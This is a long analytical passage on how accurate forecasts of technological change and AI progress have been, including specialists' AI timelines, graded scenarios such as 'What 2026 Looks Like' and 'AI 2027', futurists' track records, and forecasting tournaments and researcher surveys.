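Selection, copying and silence are reasons to distrust a field's published forecasts. But people who study a technology full-time usually know more about it than people who don't, and if a dramatic change is close, they should be among the first to notice. Their early forecasts would then be roughly right, and everyone else's too late.

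### Where an advantage could come from

Grace suggested that AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see human-level AI coming, while the evidence reaches other AI researchers later and the public later still. This would explain the order of the groups' predicted dates in the MIRI collection just as well as selection bias does.

Staff at AI companies also use systems that outsiders have not seen. Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. For those six weeks, its staff knew something about the state of AI that other forecasters could only guess. But six weeks is much shorter than the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Inside knowledge could justify a gap that large only if it greatly changed someone's view of how hard the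 remaining problems are.

Knowing the published trend is a more promising advantage than knowing secrets. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Suppose AI can manage one-hour tasks today and could manage half-hour tasks seven months ago. Someone who expects another half-hour every seven months will predict tasks of three and a half hours after 35 months, while someone who expects continued doubling will predict 32 hours. The first person would expect AI to take 185 years to reach tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours, while the second would expect it to take just over four years.

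Revenue has also grown faster than common sense suggested. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026, though You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI’s most important number* that it was natural to expect growth to slow as AI companies became large. Even a simple exponential trend could be too cautious. Epoch AI fitted one that projected Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion a year, but Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

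Extending a trend can also go badly wrong. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, and suggest that the recent acceleration may be a one-off jump caused by better coding tools. Specialists who take exponential trends seriously will forecast better than outsiders while the trends last and worse when they end.

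### Grace's comparison of the curves

Grace plotted the share of each group who thought that human-level AI would probably have arrived by each date. She considered three possible influences on the AI researchers' curve. Selection should favour the early part of the curve. Knowledge should narrow the curve or remove dates that only less informed people predict. If AGI researchers are too optimistic about their own projects, the planning fallacy should shorten all their predicted waits by the same fraction, such as a half.

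The earlier example of an event with a median expected wait of 40 years shows why this comparison could not settle the matter. The table's figures for the planning fallacy and for knowledge are assumptions chosen to give the same median as the gentler selection rule.

| Explanation | Median wait | Range for the middle two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before any effect | 40 years | 20–80 years |
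| Selection: each halving of the wait doubles the chance of joining | 25 years | 12–49 years |
| Planning fallacy: every wait is 38% shorter | 25 years | 12–49 years |
| Selection: only people who expect under 20 years join | 15 years | 10–18 years |
| Knowledge: the spread is half as wide | 25 years | 18–35 years |

The gentler selection rule and the planning fallacy produce exactly the same curve, so we could not distinguish them even with a million forecasts. A narrow band of forecasts would be evidence against both, but it would not show that specialists know more. A strict cut-off for joining would also produce a narrow band, as would a group whose members have talked each other into agreement.

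The groups in the MIRI collection were small and its dates were loosely interpreted, which made the comparison even harder. With so few people, one group's band could easily look a quarter narrower than the other's by chance.

Other information could distinguish between the explanations. Asking people when they expect dramatic change before they choose a field would reveal any selection effect, and comparing specialists' past project plans with the results would reveal any planning fallacy. The best test of specialists' knowledge is whether their forecasts come true, and a few have written forecasts detailed enough to check.

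### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI might develop in each of the next five years. An independent evaluator graded 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
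| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo's prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations particularly impressed the evaluator. A reader pointed to a model that had used about 3 × 10²⁵, which is close for a quantity that had been growing many times over. Kokotajlo also expected chatbots to earn enough by 2023 to repay their training costs within about a year.

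The grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition and changed several after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland. Graders can also disagree. Among the most impressive claims, the evaluator listed the one that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Collier (2026), interviewing Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, pointed out that companies did train some bigger models that year.

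Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology. A model that predicts text could become a chatbot. A chatbot could write "notes to self" while working on a problem, and several such models could check each other's work. AI companies took each of these steps roughly when he predicted, though he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. If his account is right, his advantage in 2021 came from thinking carefully about public evidence rather than seeing unreleased systems.

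His mistakes went in both directions, so he was not simply expecting everything too soon. He did expect new chip factories too soon, as well as far more AI propaganda than anyone has detected and separate internets built by rival political and religious groups. But he predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when by his own account there were already billions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that he predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI's first win over people at the negotiation game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. (Kokotajlo thinks the Diplomacy result was partly a cheat, because the human players didn't know they were facing an AI.) The evaluator judged the scenario too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

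### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives more numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was its first self-assessment of them. The table compares some of the scenario's figures with what happened, using You and Bye's report for 2026 revenue.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
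| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival companies in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in 2026 | $55 billion | $65 billion by the end of July |

The authors underestimated revenue in both years. Anthropic's accounting somewhat exaggerates the second gap. When customers buy its models through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales.

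Lifland and colleagues estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. For example, something that took 12 months in the scenario and 16 months in reality moved at 75% of the predicted pace. Early in 2026 they put the overall figure at about 65%, and in August they raised it to 70–90%.

The choice of method strongly affects these figures. In the first grading, averaging the categories gave 58–66%, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. In August the authors also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% does not necessarily mean that progress sped up. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the scenario in the first grading, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting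 level. They made both gradings before METR's November report, which led them to raise their estimate of that speed-up sharply.

Progress slower than the scenario's does not show that Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecasts were too early. They set the scenario around the year they considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts, so it should usually run ahead of events. In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 70–90% of that pace, this would happen between about March and October 2027, two to nine months later.

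### Whether the successful forecasters were lucky

Many people make bold forecasts, and the public remembers the ones that came true. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and several other people at AI companies had expected AGI by now. Kokotajlo's own success could be the luckiest result from a large group of forecasters.

The best evidence for this worry is Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, which tested a mathematical model partly on data from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. Every six months, about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment (FT Alphaville, *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, 2011). Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist who correctly predicted the most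 extreme outcomes had the worst record overall. This person got six of them right but missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013).

Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Suppose inflation averages 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Forecasters see a signal equal to next year's inflation plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of one point. The most accurate forecast is halfway between 2% and the signal. A careless forecaster repeats the signal, which doubles the average squared error. But if inflation reaches 4%, the careless forecaster has a 69% chance of having predicted at least 3.5%, while the careful one has only a 16% chance. Selecting forecasters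 because they predicted high inflation will therefore usually favor the careless ones.

This finding applies less well to Kokotajlo's first scenario, because the evaluator graded its failures along with its successes. Overreaction would show up in that kind of record, as it did in the economists' average errors. A remarkable full record can still be luck if enough people tried. If guesswork got each claim right 35% of the time, independently of the others, about 1.5% of guessers would get at least 19 of 35 right, so about three writers out of 200 would match or beat Kokotajlo's score. Few people wrote anything so detailed in 2021, which makes luck less likely. But the claims were related, so one correct guess, that language models would keep improving as they grew, could have made many of them come true together.

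*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill than his 2021 scenario. He was already known for the first scenario when he and his co-authors published the second, so nobody picked it out afterwards because it had succeeded. If he had merely been lucky in 2021, the second scenario should have been no better than an average forecast. So far it has been roughly right about AI's abilities, though it predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. This is good evidence of skill, but its authors graded it themselves, and its first two years were easier to predict than the later ones.

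### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting society

Denrell distinguishes tasks such as sprinting, where only a skilled person can win, from tasks such as trading shares, where results vary so much that unskilled people often win. AI's test scores have followed fairly steady trends, so skilled forecasters can do better than unskilled ones. Elections and government decisions seldom follow such trends.

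Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters owe their reputations to predicting the technology, which is easier than predicting its political and social effects. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an advantage over the market.) The technical claims in *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while those about propaganda, censorship and a divided internet mostly failed. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China's government starts merging the country's AI research under one leading company in mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Its authors say their largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they wonder whether they used the wrong survey to measure it.

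Nardo relies on the earlier evaluation and on Kokotajlo's interview with Collier, so the argument does not add a separate measurement. Not all the errors outside technology suggest that forecasters exaggerate AI's effects, since revenue and user numbers are also social outcomes and both grew faster than Kokotajlo predicted. When Collier suggested that people with early dates underestimate how long things take in the physical world, Kokotajlo conceded the point about chip factories but noted that he had predicted no self-driving cars. The clearest failures were in predicting what governments, political movements and religious groups would choose to do.

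Politics increasingly affects how fast companies can build AI, and therefore when milestones arrive. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast when milestones would arrive if development went as fast as technology allows. If a government slowed development, they could arrive much later, but the delay wouldn't show that the technical forecast was wrong.

### Direction and speed

Williams accepts that specialists have been right about the direction of change. He cites the trend in task lengths and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude. But he doubts that AI will improve itself as quickly, become as powerful or transform society as suddenly as many specialists expect, partly because changes on that scale are extremely rare, so a forecast of one in the next few years needs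 very strong evidence.

Kokotajlo told Collier that people misuse this principle, and that two hundred years ago it would have led economists to reject most of the growth that followed. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, a person who predicted they would not live through an industrial revolution would have been right. Her reply is a good reason to start with a low probability for any particular decade, but the progress measured in AI since 2019 supports a higher one for this decade.

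The successes so far are much weaker evidence about how fast AI would progress after it takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario's first two years mainly on existing trends, and warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. In the scenario, AI needs about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. They thought this could plausibly take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

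## How older forecasts of technological change turned out

The later years covered by *AI 2027* are still to come, but many predictions of dramatic change made long before the current AI boom have passed their dates. Most graders of old forecasts check only whether an event had happened by its predicted date. To learn whether a forecaster's dates tended to be too early, they would also have to check which of the missed events happened later and which of the successes happened long before their dates.

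### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The book became one of the most respected works of professional futurism. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technical experts grade each forecast independently. The grades were 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for "just wrong" and 5 for "What were they thinking?"

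In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) reported that experts gave about 45% of the forecasts an average grade of 2 or better. They gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and nuclear explosives for mining.

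Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a chance of between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main hundred more than 83%, though they also deny in the book that they are trying to predict anything in particular. If they gave every item 90% and 45% happened, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. On those assumptions, their average probability was twice the share of events that happened, so the list as a whole predicted innovations too early.

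It is harder to say how many of the missing innovations were merely late. If four experts gave a forecast a 2 and four gave it a 4, the average would be 3, or "not yet", although none of them had chosen that grade. Some innovations failed because nobody wanted them. The economist John Kay gives automated grocery stores as an example. The grading also did not penalize forecasts that dated an innovation too late, because every item had the same deadline. An innovation that arrived in 1970 counted as a success even if Kahn and Wiener had expected it in 1999.

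### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil gave more dates than most futurists. Stuart Armstrong split the chapter on 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that 42% of their marks were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% of marks on the true side and 57% on the false side. Kurzweil graded a similar set of 147 predictions himself and counted 127 (86%) as right, including 12 that were a year or two off.

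The software engineer Dan Luu gave a much lower figure in a 2022 review of famous futurists. He graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia exactly as written and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Some of the difference comes from the choice of predictions, but most of it probably comes from partial credit. A lenient grader may give some credit for predicting the right technology ten years too soon, while a strict grader gives none.

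The predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. Karnofsky (2022) reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that volunteers marked 52% of them flatly false, and that negative marks outnumbered positive ones by almost three to one. All the volunteers who graded five predictions about lifelike virtual reality called them false. The prediction that society would still have an underclass received the best average mark.

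Some of Kurzweil's missed predictions came true later than he forecast. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough only in the previous few years. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil also expected by 2019, were still not close to arriving. The reader thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology.

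If Kurzweil is always about ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If he instead expects change to happen twice as fast as it does, his ten-year forecasts would take twenty years to come true and his twenty-year forecasts would take forty, until 2039. His lower score for 2019 fits the second explanation better, although long-range forecasts also fail more often for other reasons.

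In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, so his forecast had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. Luu attributes the original error partly to generous rounding. Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, but the real figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

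### Famous futurists and industry insiders

To avoid picking forecasters for their successes or failures, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough clear predictions to score. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for the first part of a 1997 book, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10% for a 1998 book. The others were too vague, had made too few predictions or had set their dates too far ahead.

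He did not count early and late misses separately, but nearly all his examples are of changes that came late or never. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space settlement, expected many space colonies by about 2010. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. Pessimists made the same kind of error. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

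Luu blames the forecasters' errors on a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, that they applied to subjects they understood only superficially. Talking to experts did not prevent these errors. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists and presented his book as their emerging consensus, yet he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020.

For contrast, Luu looked at people who knew one industry well. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored them as 50% correct as written and 78–89% correct with credit for being roughly right. Change came slightly more slowly than Yegge expected. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that correctly predicted the browser would become a more important platform than any operating system, although the memos included too few dates for Luu to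 score them.

Luu chose the insiders from memory because he knew they had done well, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that specialists forecast better than generalists. Microsoft's leaders could also be badly wrong with the same kind of inside information. Steve Ballmer, then the company's chief executive, expected too little change when he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

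### Early forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, made the best-known failed forecasts in their field. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser traced these forecasts to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate what the two men said.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
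| 1957 | Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| 1960 | Simon: machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1980 | Not yet: at least 46 years too early |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine: a machine will match an average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Not yet: at least 48 years too early |
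| 1972 | Median of 63 computer scientists: computers will reach adult human intelligence | 2022 | Not yet: at least 4 years too early |

The chess forecast comes from a lecture that Simon delivered for himself and Newell. In it they said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). Chess took 40 years instead of the ten they expected.

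Simon's more famous claim was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, which would put the deadline in 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon predicted much more accurately that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work, in handling rough surroundings and in services that depend on meeting people face to face.

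Minsky may never have made his best-known forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher who had talked to Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky was undoubtedly optimistic. In 1961 Minsky, who was 33 and would live until 2016, wrote that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", as the Maes-Garreau law would predict. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

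In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Turing, guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed his date by 16 years and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years and 42% said in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median wait of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys. Michie had 63 respondents, while the MIRI collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The famous quotations therefore come from a small and unusually hopeful part of the field.

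Muehlhauser suggests that many early researchers were sceptics, who had less reason to write about the future. One exception was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1961 that tasks such as language translation might need a different type of computer. The most detailed criticism came from outside the field, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser expected the criticism to be weak but judged it largely correct. Dreyfus was well informed and understood the difficulties better than some of the leading specialists did.

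### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. A common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test this claim, he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

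Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the authors' non-fiction. The table gives the results for predictions for at least 30 years ahead. The last column counts ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the unclear ones | Share right if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
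| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He was particularly impressed by Asimov, who in 1964 predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. Among predictions that Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 48% right, Clarke 58%, and Heinlein only 6%. Karnofsky admitted that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. He argued that today's AI forecasters, who weigh evidence and state probabilities, should do better than novelists making casual guesses.

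Luu accused Karnofsky of repeatedly interpreting the evidence too generously. Karnofsky had left near misses out of his percentages instead of counting them as misses. Arb had marked as correct some passages that could hardly have been wrong, including a series of questions about computers in sport and a claim that something "may well" happen. Luu also thought that stating probabilities adds little if the forecaster has guessed the most important number in the calculation.

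Luu's criticism of the Kurzweil figures is less convincing. Karnofsky had relied on the volunteers' total number of "true" and "false" marks, which Luu called meaningless because people could skip predictions. But the 34 volunteers marked an average of 91 of the 105 predictions about 2019, so skipping probably did not change the total much. Luu instead averaged the marks for each prediction, and only three averages rounded to "true". This method is strict. If seven people call a prediction true and three call it weakly false, the average rounds to "weakly true".

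Much of the dispute is about what a forecast is for. A forecaster who is right about the technology but wrong about the date by a decade can still help someone who wants to know which technologies are possible, while someone planning for a particular year needs Luu's standard. Neither standard measures whether the forecasts were too early, and Arb's data could rarely show this because most of the predictions had no date. For those, Arb used the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

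### Other problems in grading old predictions

Graders have a lot of freedom when a forecast is vaguely worded. Albright's experts disagreed most about forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any later development could satisfy. A strict grader has to exclude such forecasts, and the remaining ones may not be typical. Muehlhauser looked for other long-range forecasts to study but found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too imprecise to judge (Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

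Splitting a passage into separate predictions can change its score. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel by 2009, but thought local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a single failed forecast scored 50%.

Graders can also err by being too strict. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. A reader objected to the grade in the discussion of Karnofsky's article. The blog post *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* calls Heinlein's forecasts "both bold and accurate", while Karnofsky thought his record looked really bad.

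Whether a forecast counts as a failure can depend on the date of the grading too. *What we got wrong*, by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), lists computer translation among the failed predictions and says that the technology will always need a human translator. AI now routinely translates without one, so the forecast was only early. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the worst forecasts did not come true.

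People also remember forecasts selectively. If 20 of a futurist's 500 predictions come true, the futurist has enough successes to fill a book, and a critic has many more failures to choose from. Simon's twenty-year forecast is famous partly because it was so wrong, while few people remember that 42% of Michie's respondents expected to wait more than fifty years. Anyone who judges a field by its best-remembered forecasts is therefore likely to confirm the view they started with.

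### Which forecasts came too early

The largest study of ordinary technology forecasts found no tendency to predict events too early. Analysts working for the US Department of Defense collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 academic, industry and government documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye and colleagues (2013) report in an associated article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it.

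That balance may hide some forecasts that were too early, because nobody can measure the wait for an event that has not happened. Suppose that, of 100 predicted events, 30 happen earlier than forecast, 30 happen later, and 40 have not happened by the time of grading. The forecasts of the 60 events that happened show no overall bias, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too early.

Even so, these forecasters look much less biased than the famous futurists, probably because many of them were predicting modest improvements. Many of the futurists' successful predictions were that little would change. Kurzweil was right about the underclass, and Asimov was right that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. The bolder claims usually failed because change came late or never came. According to *Futurism’s Track Record*, a summary of impressions from histories of technology, futurists were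 often too optimistic about dates, but they judged what was feasible far better than the educated opinion of their time, which greatly underestimated what would become possible.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. An expert's belief that a technology is coming may therefore deserve more trust than their predicted date.

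The errors also differ by field. Albright reports that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with no more than half in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and aerospace. Kay thinks that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in almost every field except electronics, where they would have expected too little. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. According to EUISS, mobile phones and television arrived earlier than people had predicted.

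Albright recommends looking for sustained trends in an underlying technology, because falling costs let more people experiment, which keeps the trend going. But a forecaster can be right about a trend and still be wrong about how people will use the technology. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

Human-level AI was the main exception to the good record of computing forecasts. Simon and Minsky predicted it decades too early, while other computing forecasts from the same period did well. They had a few impressive programs but no measured trend in general ability to extend. Today's forecasters have years of data on the tasks AI can complete, so they resemble the successful computing forecasters more than they resemble Simon and Minsky. But when they have to guess what happens after the trends in that data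 end, the older record gives more reason to expect their dates to be too early.

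## How forecasts of AI made since 2022 have turned out

Since 2022, organisers of tournaments and surveys have asked specialists and generalists the same questions about AI and recorded their answers as probabilities, scores or dates. The records keep wrong answers as well as right ones, and graders seldom have to guess what a forecaster meant. Enough questions have resolved to check whether the people who expected the most change were the least accurate.

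### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

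| AI's achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

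Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further from the outcome on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single question. In that case, the odds in the experts' favour would be only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

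Forecasts of climate technology erred in the other direction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the median forecasts for 2024:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

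People rarely devote a career to a technology they expect to fail, so selection bias would lead experts in both fields to expect more progress than superforecasters, and they did. If the experts had differed only in knowing more, their forecasts should have been more accurate in both fields, but they were more accurate only in AI. Optimists with no special knowledge would have produced the same pattern, because they forecast well when progress is faster than expected and badly when it is slower.

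This comparison slightly supports the selection explanation. It is based on only two climate questions, and the experts in the two fields were different people. The AI experts may have known a great deal about AI while the climate experts knew little about the price of hydrogen. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' view of AI, which was further from the truth regardless of why the experts were bolder.

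Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own subject were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than they would have been by assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

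The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. They compared the accuracy of participants' forecasts for the years to 2025 with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. A question like this can provide strong evidence for people who expect early change but very little against them.

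### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have answered similar questions since 2016, when 352 of them predicted dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those dates with what had happened about six years later and judged them "just right" overall, with no clear tendency to be too early or too late.

In later surveys, researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. Those surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later the estimate was 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI may already have been able to do it by the time of that second survey and certainly could by 2024. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the progress of language models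 in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

Researchers were most wrong about mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives median waits from the 2023 survey of 22 years for AI to prove theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years for it to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the question about open problems again. Todd reports that their median date was about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 survey.

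AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, less than two years after that survey. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median alone does not show how surprised a respondent should be, because a person whose median is thirty years may still give the event some chance of happening within two. But even an extremely unsure respondent, for whom one standard deviation was a factor of four, would have put about two-thirds of their probability between 7.5 and 120 years and only 2.5% on two years or less.

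Most of these researchers do not work on AGI, and expecting it soon was not why they joined the field. They knew the technology far better than the public did, but their forecasts were still decades too late. 80,000 Hours points out that knowing how to build a particular kind of model may not help much in judging how fast the whole field will move.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Answers from separate surveys are hard to compare because the respondents change each time. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set up a standing panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the plan to send the panel regular sets of questions for three years. This will let the organisers track how the same people's forecasts change and score them as the outcomes become known.

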